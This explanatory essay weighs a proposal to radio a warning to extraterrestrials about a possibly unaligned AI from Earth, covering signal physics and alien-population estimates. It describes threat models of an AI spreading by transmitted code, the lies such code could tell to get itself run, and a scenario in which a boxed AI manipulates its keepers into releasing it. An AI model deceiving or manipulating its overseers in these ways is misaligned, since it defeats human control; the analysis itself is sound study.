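# Should humanity warn extraterrestrial civilizations about a dangerous AI from Earth?

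## The proposal and what it hopes to achieve

The warning is a proposed radio broadcast from Earth to any alien civilizations that might be listening. Its senders would say that people may soon build a machine intelligence they cannot control, and that later signals from Earth may come from that machine. James Miller, an economist, and Alexey Turchin, who writes about threats to human survival, proposed the broadcast in *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*. They published this short post on 12 November 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where people argue about AI risk.

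The proposal concerns an unaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people and with goals that conflict with human interests. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, a machine whose only goal is to make more paper clips. According to Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom invented it to correct the habit of picturing such machines as very clever math nerds. The machine could harm people without any hostility toward them, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else.

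The same is true of other planets, so an AI of this sort would have no reason to stop at Earth. Radio signals travel at the speed of light, which no ship can reach. Miller and Turchin therefore expect the AI to expand by radio first, sending alien civilizations a program that would install a copy of the AI if they ran it. Turchin calls this a SETI-attack, after SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, in which astronomers look and listen for signals but don't send any.

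Deliberately sending messages to extraterrestrials is called METI, for messaging extraterrestrial intelligence. The first modern attempt was sent from the Arecibo radio telescope in 1974 toward a star cluster thousands of light-years away. It was probably too brief for anyone to detect, and its makers mainly wanted to demonstrate that the equipment could send such a message. The proposed warning would also be METI, but an unusual kind, because its senders would be asking the recipients to distrust anything that later arrives from Earth.

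The universe is old and large, yet no one has observed an alien civilization. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950. Williams (2026), in *Beyond Fermi's Paradox XVIII*, notes that the question is still unanswered. Three possible answers matter for the warning. Other civilizations may not exist, they may be too distant to have noticed Earth, or one may already be watching while keeping out of sight.

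### What the message would contain, and where it would go

In the core of the message, Miller and Turchin warn that Earth may soon undergo a major transition as its inhabitants develop advanced AI. Some later communications from Earth could contain instructions or code that, if followed, would replicate a hostile AI and destroy the civilization that received them. They therefore advise listeners never to execute, compile or build anything sent from Earth until they have "somehow verified" that no malicious AI controls the planet. Miller and Turchin don't specify how listeners could verify this. The warning can help an alien civilization only if that civilization follows this do-not-run instruction.

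They suggest that the message could also include a reciprocity rule, in which humanity asks listeners to treat an AI more favorably if it has treated its creators well, and promises to do the same for any AI the listeners create. Turchin would add a request for help.

*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* says only that "we" would send the warning. In the discussion under the post, Turchin says that one party could act alone, perhaps even with a privately owned transmitter, and he thinks that waiting for agreement would take many years. He adds that the sender must make the transmission public, because otherwise it could not restrain a future AI. The post suggests using larger equipment, either the Deep Space Network, which NASA uses to communicate with its spacecraft, or an instrument like the one at Arecibo. Operators would send a short, repeating digital message in several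 formats during quiet periods, so the project would need no new infrastructure.

Miller and Turchin begin with nearby stars that may have habitable planets as targets, then argue that it may be better to start with clusters of Sun-like stars in the Andromeda galaxy. They reason that nearby civilizations probably know about Earth already, and that distant ones would have longer to prepare. Andromeda is 2.5 million light-years away. According to a reply in the same discussion, a ship at 90% of the speed of light would take about 2.78 million years to get there, arriving some 280,000 years after a warning sent when it departed. This interval is proportional to distance, so the same ship would reach a star 100 light-years away only 11 years after the warning.

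The 280,000-year head start is over ships. A hostile program sent by signal one year after the warning would arrive one year after it, whether at Andromeda or at the nearest star. The listeners therefore get the full head start only if they obey the instruction not to run such a program, which leaves the AI with no faster route than ships.

One reader asked why the plan skips most of the Milky Way. A civilization 1,000 light-years away sees Earth as it was about a thousand years ago, before there was any radio or industry to observe, so it would know hardly more about AI on Earth than a civilization in Andromeda would. Turchin prefers Andromeda because one beam would cover many stars there at once, and because its inhabitants are too far away to have reached Earth already. Neither reason shows that anyone at that distance could detect the signal.

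### Five aims, and who has to exist for each

Miller and Turchin hope for several quite different benefits from one broadcast:

- It might protect alien civilizations. Listeners who refuse to run foreign code close off the AI's quickest way of spreading. The moral case at the end of the post rests on this. If life is common and superintelligence rare, then releasing such an AI endangers every living world in the region, which the authors call "a moral catastrophe trillions of times worse" than anything people have done before.
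- It might earn goodwill from aliens who already watch Earth. Hidden observers would be unlikely to let a paperclip maximizer consume the galaxy, and they might stop it peacefully or by annihilating everyone here. The authors think observers might treat humanity better if it had at least tried to warn others.
- It might lower what an AI expects to gain from a takeover. An attempt to seize Earth carries some risk of destruction for the AI, and the faster it could expand afterward, the more risk it would accept. A warning that slows the expansion makes the gamble a little less attractive.
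- It might improve how a victorious AI treats people. Under the reciprocity rule, an AI that kept its creators alive and well could expect better treatment from other civilizations. Failing that, the text of the message would enter the AI's training data and might lead it to give more weight to the existence of biologically evolved aliens.
- It might alarm people on Earth. A civilization that warns its neighbors about itself makes the danger concrete.

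Only the first two aims, protecting aliens and earning their goodwill, require extraterrestrials to exist. A warning can protect aliens only if they receive it in time, understand it, believe it and have no adequate defense of their own. Earning goodwill requires an observer close enough to affect events on Earth. Such an observer can presumably see what is happening here already, so the message would tell them almost nothing new, and any credit humanity earned would be for the gesture of sending it.

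The two aims that concern the AI's own conduct could succeed even if no extraterrestrials exist. They require an AI that cannot rule out an audience and thinks this audience might act on the warning. The effect on the public requires press coverage, but neither extraterrestrials nor a superintelligence.

Turchin considers influencing the AI the main purpose. In reply to a critic, he compared the broadcast to shouting out of an open window that a man named Jack is in the room and intends to kill you. You do not know whether police are outside, but neither does Jack, so the shout may change what he decides to do.

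The comparison explains two features of the plan. The broadcast must be public because Jack has to hear the shout. The targets should be distant partly because Jack must not be able to check that the street is empty. Miller and Turchin argue that an AI would have to wait for light to make the round trip before it could conclude that nobody was there, which for Andromeda would take 5 million years. The comparison also shows a weakness in the plan. The critic replied that civilizations old enough to threaten a superintelligence would have their own means of monitoring Earth, so a broadcast would change nothing, just as a shout would not change Jack's position if the police were already watching the window. The plan therefore depends on the AI taking seriously the possibility of civilizations that could threaten it but do not already know about it.

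The post also makes three weaker arguments. The first draws on the "dark forest", the idea that civilizations stay silent because any that reveals itself may be destroyed. Miller and Turchin imagine a reverse dark forest, in which civilizations stay mostly silent so that dangerous AIs can't be sure who is out there. This extends the open window argument to the whole galaxy. The second argument is that a civilization that expects to build an unaligned AI should start listening for alien signals, because a friendly alien AI might be its last chance. That may be right, but people could listen without sending anything. Finally, Miller and Turchin suggest that if the world is a computer simulation, a message to aliens might make it interesting enough to keep running. The same reasoning would support almost any spectacular act, so it gives no particular reason to send a message.

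### Where the idea came from

The proposal combines two older lines of thought, one of which began in fiction. In Fred Hoyle's novel *A for Andromeda*, astronomers receive a signal that describes a computer and a program for it. They build the machine out of greed for the technology it offers, and it turns out to be hostile. The roboticist Hans Moravec generalized the idea in *Mind Children* (1988), where an AI downloaded from space fools its hosts, destroys them and uses their planet to send out copies of itself.

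Richard Carrigan, a physicist at Fermilab, brought the subject to SETI researchers. In *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004), he asked whether a signal might infect the computers that process it and how one could decontaminate it. Programmers objected that aliens could hardly attack machines whose languages they had never seen. Carrigan's second paper, summarized in Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006), added that senders can transmit very large messages at the speed of light with few resources, and that a message's size could hide its purpose. By then he was also considering bait that would lead people to build a dangerous device themselves, which would require no knowledge of human computers.

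Turchin discussed this on LessWrong in *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search* and developed it in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*. The latter proposed new rules for astronomers, including one that no one should run any program or build any mechanism described in an alien message. Turchin originally wrote that rule to protect Earth from an infected civilization elsewhere. The do-not-run instruction in the 2025 proposal gives the same rule to other civilizations because Earth may become the infected one.

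In an earlier paper, *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* (2018), Turchin also judged that any extraterrestrials whose signals could have reached Earth are most likely AIs. This is a difficulty for the proposal because AIs would have little use for advice about dangerous programs.

The other line is writing addressed to machines that do not exist yet, such as Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021). In the open letter *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, James D. Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and colleagues ask a future AI to spare humanity out of self-interest. One reason they give is that treating people well could show aliens that the AI is trustworthy, while exterminating people could provoke alien observers into destroying it. Chakrabarti published an updated version, *Epistle to the Successor* (2025), a few months before the warning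 was proposed.

The reciprocity rule is based on these letters, with one change. In the letters, an AI is asked to imagine what aliens might think of it. Under the new proposal, humanity would actually write to the aliens and let the AI find out that humanity had done so.

### The costs that the authors concede

Miller and Turchin admit that a warning has two drawbacks, one of which is that it could hurt Earth's credibility in the long run. If people go on to build an aligned AI, aliens who received the warning may distrust every later signal from Earth, including honest ones. Miller and Turchin reply that silence is risky too, because a civilization that knew of the danger and kept quiet could look selfish.

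The other drawback is that most people would find the campaign bizarre, which could damage the standing of everyone who works on AI safety. A quiet transmission would avoid most of that, but it would also give up nearly all the intended benefits on Earth, because those require both the AI and the public to know that someone sent the message. Secrecy would leave only the benefits that depend on real aliens, which are the least likely to occur.

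Proponents of a warning do not count the danger of revealing Earth's position as a drawback, because they think any society able to do harm could have detected life here long ago from the chemistry of the atmosphere. Several readers of the proposal disagreed.

Whether to send the warning depends first on whether an AI could spread by radio and whether any civilization could use the advice. If so, the signal has to be strong enough to detect, and strangers have to be able to read it and believe it without dismissing everything that honest senders on Earth might say afterward. The effect on an unaligned AI needs separate treatment because the warning could influence it even after failing on all those points. The way listeners might act toward Earth also needs separate treatment. It makes sense to ask who has the right to send such a message, what a campaign would cost, and whether chances this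 small can justify it only after considering these questions.

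## Whether an AI could spread by radio, and who could use a warning

The do-not-run instruction is worth sending only if a program from Earth could ruin the civilization that ran it. Turchin bases the SETI-attack on two premises. The first is that someone can write a dangerous AI as an ordinary computer program small enough to transmit. The second is that technological civilizations exist near enough to receive a large amount of data but far enough away that traveling to them is slow or difficult.

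For the first premise to hold, Turchin thinks the program has to beat its hosts at a few kinds of contest and know more than they do about astrophysics, electronics, computer science and game theory. It doesn't have to be conscious or creative, or pass for one of them in conversation. The program's size is the harder problem. Turchin takes a gigabyte as the rough size of a human mind, a figure from Carrigan, and imagines a transmitter that sends 100 bits a second, which would need two and a half years to send a gigabyte. At that rate, an AI with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 2,500 years.

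The attack therefore works best with a "seed AI", a minimal program that learns and improves itself after it arrives while keeping its original goal. Nobody knows how small a seed could be. The human genome fits in less than a gigabyte, which is some evidence that the instructions for building a learner can be short, though a genome works only inside a living cell, which a radio signal could not supply. An AI with Earth's industry behind it could also build a much faster transmitter, so the size of the program would probably make the attack harder but not prevent it.

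### From beacon to program

The attack starts with a beacon so plainly artificial that astronomers will turn more telescopes toward it. Turchin suggests a star inside a Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors that captures most of the star's light. The power a beacon needs depends on the distance. In *Weird question*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offered a prize for working out whether people would already have noticed aliens trying to attract attention from halfway across the observable universe. He guessed that 0.1% of a galaxy's power would be plenty, though he was "definitely not sure". That is the output of hundreds of millions of stars. An AI that had just taken over Earth would have one star at most, so its first victims would have to be much closer.

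A weaker transmitter beside the beacon carries the actual message, a stream of ones and zeros that repeats so that listeners can recover parts lost to noise. The sender begins with pictures, divided into lines and frames as in early television, with a marker at the end of each line. Turchin chooses pictures because a species that builds radio receivers can probably make sense of a flat image, given that eyes evolved independently 50 to 100 times on Earth. Such a species will also know what is inside a radio, so the sender can show a transistor or a resistor next to a symbol. After enough of these pairs, the sender can use the symbols to draw a circuit.

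The circuit is a computer, which can be very simple. A Turing machine, a minimal mathematical model of a computer, needs only a few tens of logic elements and, in the version Turchin describes, six commands. It can run any program, though perhaps very slowly. The listeners wouldn't have to build it, because they could simulate it on their own computers at trillions of steps a second. The program follows, perhaps on a separate frequency. Only the program is essential to the attack, and everything sent before it is there to show the listeners that it is a program and what kind of machine it runs on.

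The listeners also need a reason to run it, and Turchin lists several ways a sender could trick them. The sender might admit that the program is an AI but lie about its goals, presenting it as a gift that will cure diseases and provide energy. It might promise power over everyone else who receives the message, which would start a race to run it first. It might report an approaching enemy and invite the listeners into an alliance that requires a certain installation. Or it might offer access to a galactic library, for which the listeners must build a better receiver, including computers. In a subtler version, the listeners believe they have intercepted a message meant for someone else.

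The message needs to persuade only a few of the groups that receive it. Suppose 10,000 groups on a planet hold the message, and each independently has one chance in a thousand of running the program it contains. The chance that none of them runs it is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. If a warning made every group ten times less likely to run the program, the chance that at least one would do so is still 63%. If it made them a hundred times less likely, the chance falls to about 10%. A warning that most listeners half believe would therefore do little for a planet as divided as Earth, but far more for a society that can make one decision and enforce it.

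Once the AI is running, it takes control and sends the same message out again, as in Moravec's book, so every victim becomes a source. Turchin estimates that humanity spends less than a million dollars on deliberate messages to the stars, about a hundred-millionth of its resources, while an infected civilization would spend most of what it had. By his reckoning it would send ten million times as many signals as a healthy one, so a single infected civilization among ten million healthy ones would account for half of all signals. The ratio is a guess, but the reasoning holds over a wide range of guesses. This is awkward for the proposal, because any listeners able to follow the reasoning would already have grounds to distrust every program from space without a warning from Earth.

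### Why inspecting the message is not enough

Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible*, argue that neither examining a program before running it nor running it somewhere safe can make listeners certain that it is harmless. They consider a message safe if it is simple enough to print, such as a black-and-white image of about two million dots, because people can study it on paper without exposing any machine. Longer or more intricate messages cannot be handled this way. A sender might compress the data to save transmission time, and the instructions for unpacking it would then be a program with billions of steps, too many to work through by hand. TeX, the system mathematicians use to print equations, is a full programming language, so a file that looks like a proof could in principle contain a virus.

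This matters for the wording of the do-not-run instruction, because a listener could break it without knowing, simply by unpacking a compressed picture.

Hippke and Learned then imagine the best prison they can think of, a computer in a box on the Moon, surrounded by remote-controlled fusion bombs. It holds an AI that introduces itself as the galactic library. Its keepers have to talk to it, because otherwise they would have no reason to run it. It offers a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing power, and they accept. The cure may turn out to be a design for microscopic robots that nobody understands. One night the AI tells a guard that it can save his dying daughter. News gets out, a cult forms, and much of the public wants the government to release the AI. Hippke and Learned conclude that the AI will eventually get out if its chance of escape is above zero in every period.

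The mathematics is right only if the keepers go on running the machine and the chance of escape doesn't shrink. With a 1% risk each year, the probability of an escape within a century is 63%. Keepers who run the program for one afternoon and then use the bombs face a much smaller risk, though a clever enough AI might escape in that time. The argument shows that no procedure can guarantee safety, but it doesn't show that disaster is likely. Hippke and Learned judge the risk very small and the possible benefit very large, and they "strongly encourage" people to read a message if one arrives.

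That recommendation is probably the best evidence that a warning could add something. The two scientists believe that no box is perfect, yet they would open the message because they think a randomly chosen sender is probably harmless. A warning about a specific planet, sent by its inhabitants before the danger arose, might stop them, because it would bear on how likely that sender is to be harmless.

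### The compatibility objection

Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, thinks the danger is far-fetched. In *Scientists say space aliens could hack our planet*, Shostak (2018) compares an alien virus to a program for the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer, loaded onto a neighbor's new laptop. Real malware exploits particular machines. Stuxnet, which wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, targeted Windows. Shostak points out that aliens more than 40 light-years away could not know that personal computers exist, and those more than 80 light-years away could not know about computers at all. The virus would also take as long to reach Earth as our signals took to reach the aliens, which doubles the delay. If someone 40 light-years away wrote a virus in 2018 for the machines of 1978, it would arrive in 2058.

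An AI on Earth would face the same delay in the other direction. It would see a planet 1,000 light-years away as it was 1,000 years ago, and its program would take another 1,000 years to get there, so the program would arrive 2,000 years after the conditions the AI had observed.

This argument is convincing against a virus that has to break in unaided, but in Turchin's attack the recipients do the translating. They work out the toy computer from the diagrams, write software that imitates it, and load the program themselves, so the sender doesn't need to know which operating system they use. Hundreds of thousands of people on Earth have the skill to write such software, and some of them would do it out of curiosity.

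The difficulty then becomes comprehension rather than compatibility. Shostak expects that people would understand a real message about as well as Guglielmo Marconi, the radio pioneer, would have understood a digital television broadcast. People learning a foreign language can point at things that they and a speaker both see, which is impossible across many light-years. But a program has an advantage over other kinds of message because listeners can check whether they have understood it. If the sender starts with a short program that lists the prime numbers, a listener who misreads a command gets something other than primes and can try again. Listeners have no similar way to check that they have understood "our planet may soon fall under the control of a hostile machine", so the hostile program might be easier to convey than the warning against it.

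Shostak also notes that SETI receivers average incoming signals over seconds or minutes, which would reduce any message to "digital goo". This protects listeners only until they notice a signal. They would then build equipment to record it properly, which the attacker's beacon is meant to encourage. The averaging is a much bigger problem for a warning, which may be over by the time the listeners have built their new equipment.

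### When a signal beats a ship

Even if the attack works, a superintelligence would use it only where it has an advantage over sending ships. Signals and ships spreading out from Earth in all directions would each cover a sphere, with the signals' radius growing at the speed of light, *c*, and the ships' radius at their own speed, *v*. A sphere's volume is proportional to the cube of its radius, so the share of the signals' sphere that ships have not yet reached is 1 − (*v*/*c*)³. If ships travel at half the speed of light, that share is 87.5%, and a radio attack covers eight times the volume that ships do. At 0.9*c*, the share is 27.1%.

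A radio signal takes *D* years to reach a listener *D* light-years away, and a ship travelling at speed *v* takes *D* × *c*/*v* years, so the signal arrives *D*(*c*/*v* − 1) years before a ship launched at the same time. This interval is both the time an attacker saves by using radio instead of ships and the lead time a warning gives the listener before ships arrive.

| Ship speed | Share of the signal's sphere ahead of the ships | Lead at 50 light-years | Lead at 1,000 light-years | Lead at Andromeda |
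|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5*c* | 87.5% | 50 years | 1,000 years | 2.5 million years |
| 0.8*c* | 48.8% | 12.5 years | 250 years | 625,000 years |
| 0.9*c* | 27.1% | 5.6 years | 111 years | about 280,000 years |
| 0.99*c* | 3.0% | 6 months | 10 years | about 25,000 years |

Who could use a warning depends on how fast the AI's ships could travel. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that ships could be very fast, based on what a future civilization could plausibly build using known physics. Each probe would carry a 30-gram machine that can copy itself and build whatever it needs on arrival. A fixed launcher near the Sun would accelerate the probe, so it would need fuel only for braking. They propose a 35-tonne probe that flies at 50% of the speed of light and brakes with nuclear fission, a 15-tonne probe at 80% that uses fusion, and a 5-kilogram probe at 99% that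 uses antimatter. For the most distant galaxies, they would leave out the rocket, because the expansion of the universe does much of the braking.

"Eternity in Six Hours" estimates that dismantling Mercury for solar collectors would take 31 years, and that six hours of the Sun's output would then be enough to launch probes to every galaxy that ships could ever reach. At 99% of the speed of light, hitting a dust grain of about a trillionth of a kilogram would destroy a probe, so the plan is to send 40 to each galaxy.

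If the paper is right about the fastest probes, a radio attack would be almost pointless. Turchin cites the paper and concedes that near-light travel between galaxies would make a SETI-attack useless.

Most of the reasons for doubt concern the launcher. If a probe can withstand a million times Earth's gravity, a coilgun, which is a barrel lined with electromagnets, would have to be some 56 million kilometers long to accelerate it to 99% of the speed of light. That is roughly the distance from the Sun to Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg mention lasers and particle beams as alternatives, but a laser strong enough to push a probe to such speeds may melt it. The braking rocket also raises doubts, because its last stage, including the fusion reactor, has to work at a scale of grams.

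On the other hand, their calculation has an enormous margin. With a 500-tonne cargo instead of 30 grams, the slowest of their schemes would need 11,400 years of the Sun's output to reach every galaxy, but an AI interested only in Andromeda would need only a minute fraction of that. Nobody understands physics or engineering well enough to be 90% sure that ships can exceed 0.9*c*, or to count on them being slow.

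The formula also leaves out the time it takes to build the ships, which accounts for most of radio's advantage at short range. Radio dishes already exist, while a launcher of this kind might take decades to build. For a star 50 light-years away, an AI with ships at 0.99*c* would save six months of travel time by using radio, plus the years it would have spent on construction.

Turchin's own conditions for the attack are narrower than the proposal suggests. He describes two situations that favor it. In one, AI never gets far beyond human level, interstellar travel is impossible, and many civilizations in the same galaxy try to influence each other by radio. In the other, AI is very powerful, but ships travel at only 10% to 50% of the speed of light, and civilizations about 100 million light-years apart signal by engineering on the scale of galaxies. He thought one star 1,600 light-years away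 was probably too close for the method, and he admits that these combinations of conditions are not very probable. The danger that Miller and Turchin describe, a superintelligence that has just seized Earth and aims its radio telescopes at listeners no farther away than Andromeda, fits neither situation well.

### How much notice the warning gives

All of these leads assume that the AI travels by ship. If it is sent as a hostile signal instead, a warning gives listeners only the time between the two sending dates, since both messages take the same *D* years to arrive. A warning sent in 2027 about a program sent in 2032 gives listeners at any distance five years.

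Five years is plenty of time for a civilization to decide not to act on the AI's message, but it has to be listening when the warning arrives. A year-long warning passes each star for only a year, and people can repeat it only while they still control the transmitters. The AI can keep transmitting for as long as it likes, so it can reach civilizations that develop radio telescopes after the warning has passed.

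This makes Andromeda a poor target, at least for protecting anyone from code. Suppose civilizations there appear at a steady rate and each stays vulnerable for 100 years. Only those vulnerable when the warning passes can hear it. If ships at 0.9*c* follow 280,000 years later, the hostile program can catch civilizations that appear throughout that time. The warning therefore reaches about 100 in every 280,100 of the civilizations at risk, or 1 in 2,800. At a star 50 light-years away, the figure is 95%, because ships arrive within six years of the warning and there is hardly time for new civilizations to appear. The figure for Andromeda would be much higher if some older civilization recorded the warning and passed it on, but a civilization that attentive could presumably deal with the hostile program on its own.

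A warning is more likely to keep its lead over ships, and a society in Andromeda might do a great deal with 280,000 years. One reader of Miller and Turchin's post objected that this lead is only about one round trip across that galaxy at light speed, which leaves little time to coordinate a defense. The reply was that many places would receive the warning at nearly the same time and could prepare locally.

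But the listeners may get this lead without a message. If an AI dismantles Mercury and surrounds the Sun with collectors, the Sun will look different, and its light also travels faster than the ships. Anyone watching the Sun closely enough would see it fade soon after the warning arrived, almost 280,000 years before the fleet. A civilization in Andromeda with a receiver large enough to pick up a human transmission can probably also monitor individual stars. The warning would give such observers an explanation and at most a few decades of extra notice. It would be more useful if the AI expanded without visible construction.

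### Who is inside the vulnerable window

The main objection, raised by a reader of the proposal, is that aliens "as stupid as us" could benefit from a warning only during an extremely short period. Civilizations much younger than ours can't hear it, and older ones don't need it. Years earlier, Turchin had drawn the same distinction between naïve civilizations, which have radio telescopes and computers but no AI of their own, and expert ones, whose AI can recognize an attack. He estimated that a civilization stays vulnerable for only a few decades. On Earth, radio astronomy began in the 1930s and programmable computers appeared in the 1940s, so even a generous estimate is about a century.

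Estimates of how many civilizations are inside the window at any one time usually start from the Drake equation. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fractions of them that have planets, suitable planets, life, intelligence and detectable technology, and then by *L*, the number of years for which a civilization stays detectable. Replacing *L* with the length of the window counts only the vulnerable civilizations. Their number depends on how often new civilizations appear and how long each stays naïve. Whether they survive for a thousand years or a billion makes no difference, because the extra years fall outside the window.

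*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) gives a plausible range for each factor. If life arises on every suitable planet and the other factors are in the middle of their ranges, the Milky Way produces a detectable civilization about once every 300 years. With a window of 100 years, the expected number of vulnerable civilizations in the galaxy is then about 0.3. A circle 1,000 light-years in radius covers roughly 1/2,500 of the galaxy's disc, so the chance that one lies within that distance of Earth is about 1 in 8,000. Setting every factor to the most favorable end of its range, which is close to the best case for the proposal, gives 10,000 vulnerable civilizations in the galaxy and four within the circle.

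The assumption that life arises on every suitable planet is generous, and Sandberg and colleagues explain why people make it so easily. Most users of the Drake equation enter a single best guess for each factor. This hides the possibility that several of the factors are very small. Sandberg and colleagues give an example with nine factors that might each lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the average value, 0.1, for all nine gives one civilization per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion, and the chance that such a galaxy is empty is about 4 in 10^44. When they instead draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

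They then do the same with real ranges. The widest, for the origin of life, spans at least 200 orders of magnitude. The resulting average number of civilizations in the Milky Way is 27 million, but the median is 0.32, because a few possibilities with very many civilizations pull up the average. Before considering the results of searches for other civilizations, they put the chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy at 52% and the chance that it is alone in the observable universe at 38%.

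The lack of any sign of aliens raises both figures, by an amount that depends on which evidence is counted. Finding no signals from 1,000 nearby stars barely changes the figure for the galaxy, raising it to 53%. Finding no galaxies that a civilization has visibly harnessed for energy raises it to 66%. The largest change comes from the fact that nobody seems to have settled this part of the Milky Way, although by most estimates settling the whole galaxy would take only about ten million years. Counting that raises the figures to 99.6% for the galaxy and 85% for the observable universe.

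Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, is far more optimistic and calls the odds that humanity is alone almost vanishingly small. He multiplies a huge number of planets by an assumed fraction with intelligent life, which is the kind of reasoning Sandberg and colleagues criticize. He also cites an estimate of about 36 communicating civilizations in the Milky Way, but even if that figure is right, it doesn't help the proposal much. If 36 civilizations were spread evenly over the galaxy's disc, the nearest would typically be some 7,000 light-years away. If they stay detectable for a million years on average, the expected number inside a 100-year window is 0.0036. Naudé himself thinks that any advanced civilization people might encounter is likely to be an artificial superintelligence, which would put it well past the window.

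*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. They divide aliens into loud ones, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy, and quiet ones, which lack at least one of those traits. They then try to explain why humanity seems to have appeared early in the life of the universe. They argue that loud aliens, whom they call "grabby", will eventually fill everything, so a civilization that sees an empty sky must have arisen before they arrived. Quiet civilizations could still greatly outnumber loud ones, but only if very few of them ever turn loud.

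In a universe like this, most places at any given time are either empty or held by a civilization that has been expanding for millions of years, and a warning would be useless in both. Only young civilizations in regions that nobody has reached yet could use it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Once we can see them, it's too late* that SETI's listening can succeed only in a "tiny cosmic window", after the first light from an expanding civilization has arrived and before the civilization itself does. An AI from Earth would be a loud civilization of this kind, so its neighbors would have only that window in which to detect it.

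This assumes that people would notice large-scale expansion. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes that. If machines tend to spread without harnessing whole galaxies, an empty-looking sky is much weaker evidence that nobody is out there, and small artifacts within the solar system become a better search target. Sandberg and colleagues also allow for this possibility. The harder civilizations are to recognize systematically, the closer their estimates return to what they were before accounting for observations of the sky. That makes it more likely that others exist, but quiet machines that have already spread across the stars are experts in Turchin's sense, so they are the wrong recipients for the proposed warning.

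So the objection is largely right, but it doesn't apply to two groups. One is civilizations that have radio but no computers yet, like Earth in the late 1930s. They can't run a hostile program, but they could record a warning and have it ready when they build their first computers. Including them adds a decade or two to the period in which a warning is useful, if they develop as people did.

The other group, civilizations that see the danger of advanced AI and decide never to build it, could matter much more. They would have receivers and computers but no AI to defend them, possibly for a very long time. If just 1% of civilizations did this and lasted a million years, the average window would grow from 100 years to about 10,000, and the expected number of vulnerable civilizations in the Milky Way would rise from 0.3 to about 30. Nearly all the listeners a warning could help would then belong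 to this group. They would also be the least likely to need it, since a society that has refused for a million years to build its own AI seems unlikely to run one sent by strangers.

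## Sending a signal that can be detected

Two readers of the proposal asked for figures on how far a warning could be detected. One wanted to know what $50 million could reach in Andromeda, and whether the listeners would need an antenna the size of a solar system. The other asked whether people could get the message through even to a twin of Earth at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. Turchin replied that he thought METI theorists had such calculations, and that an AI had told him a large radio telescope might be enough. He added that more distant civilizations would use larger dishes to pick up the weaker signal. Nobody gave a figure, although it can be calculated with one formula.

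### How large a receiver the listeners need

The formula starts with effective isotropic radiated power (EIRP), the power that a transmitter radiating equally in all directions would need to look as bright to the listener as the focused beam. The Arecibo radar had a transmitter of about a megawatt, and its 300-meter dish concentrated this power some 20 million times. That gives an EIRP of 2 × 10^13 watts, roughly the rate at which humanity consumes energy. *Earth Detecting Earth* (Sheikh, Huston and colleagues, 2025) uses this value.

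The beam spreads as it travels. At twice the distance it covers four times the area, so each square meter of antenna catches a quarter of the power (the inverse-square law). The listener then has to pick the signal out of random noise from the sky and from the receiver's own electronics. The noise power is *kTB*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the noise temperature of the receiver and *B* is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies the listener lets in. For an antenna of area *A* at distance *d*:

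signal ÷ noise = (EIRP × *A*) ÷ (4π*d*² × *kTB*)

A narrow signal competes with less noise but carries less information, about one bit a second for each hertz of bandwidth.

Suppose the listeners are 100 light-years away and have a 20-kelvin receiver with a bandwidth of one hertz. The receiver's noise is 2.8 × 10^-22 watts, and Arecibo's signal arrives at 1.8 × 10^-24 watts per square meter. A dish 14 meters across, with an area of 155 square meters, would therefore collect a signal equal to the noise. Listeners in Andromeda, 25,000 times farther away, would need a dish 25,000 times wider, about 350 kilometers across, to do the same.

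Reading data takes a stronger signal than detection does. In *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate*, Billingham and Benford (2011) call for a signal ten times as strong as the noise, which requires a dish about three times as wide. Sending data faster requires an even wider dish.

| Distance | Signal equals noise | Reads 1 bit a second | Reads 100 bits a second |
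|---|---|---|---|
| 100 light-years | 14 m | 44 m | 440 m |
| 1,000 light-years | 140 m | 440 m | 4.4 km |
| Andromeda | 350 km | 1,100 km | 11,000 km |

These are ideal dishes. Real ones use perhaps 50% to 70% of their area, so they would have to be 20% to 40% wider. Billingham and Benford also think 20 kelvin is probably too optimistic.

People could easily send a signal to a twin of Earth at Proxima Centauri, where a two-meter dish would receive one bit per second. Receiving 100 bits per second in Andromeda would take a dish almost as wide as Earth.

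Repeating a message makes it easier to detect, and Miller and Turchin propose a short, repeating one. The 1974 Arecibo message had 1,679 bits. At one bit a second, it would take 28 minutes to send and could be repeated about 18,800 times in a year. An 8-kilometer dish would be enough if listeners in Andromeda could align every copy perfectly and add them together. If they could add only the power of the copies, without aligning the waves, they would need a dish of about 95 kilometers. In both cases, they would have to watch the Sun for a year and work out the message's length while each copy was too faint to distinguish from noise.

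### Why published ranges disagree

Estimates of how far Earth's transmissions carry range from a few light-years to many thousands, mostly because some people estimate how far away a signal could be detected and others how far away it could be read. Sheikh and colleagues find that a telescope like the first stage of the Square Kilometre Array, which has 197 dishes, could detect a radar like Arecibo's from 12,000 light-years away. They assume the listener spends an hour collecting a pure tone in a channel 0.01 hertz wide. Such a tone shows that someone is there but carries no message. Detecting it from the Andromeda galaxy would take a dish about 42 kilometers across.

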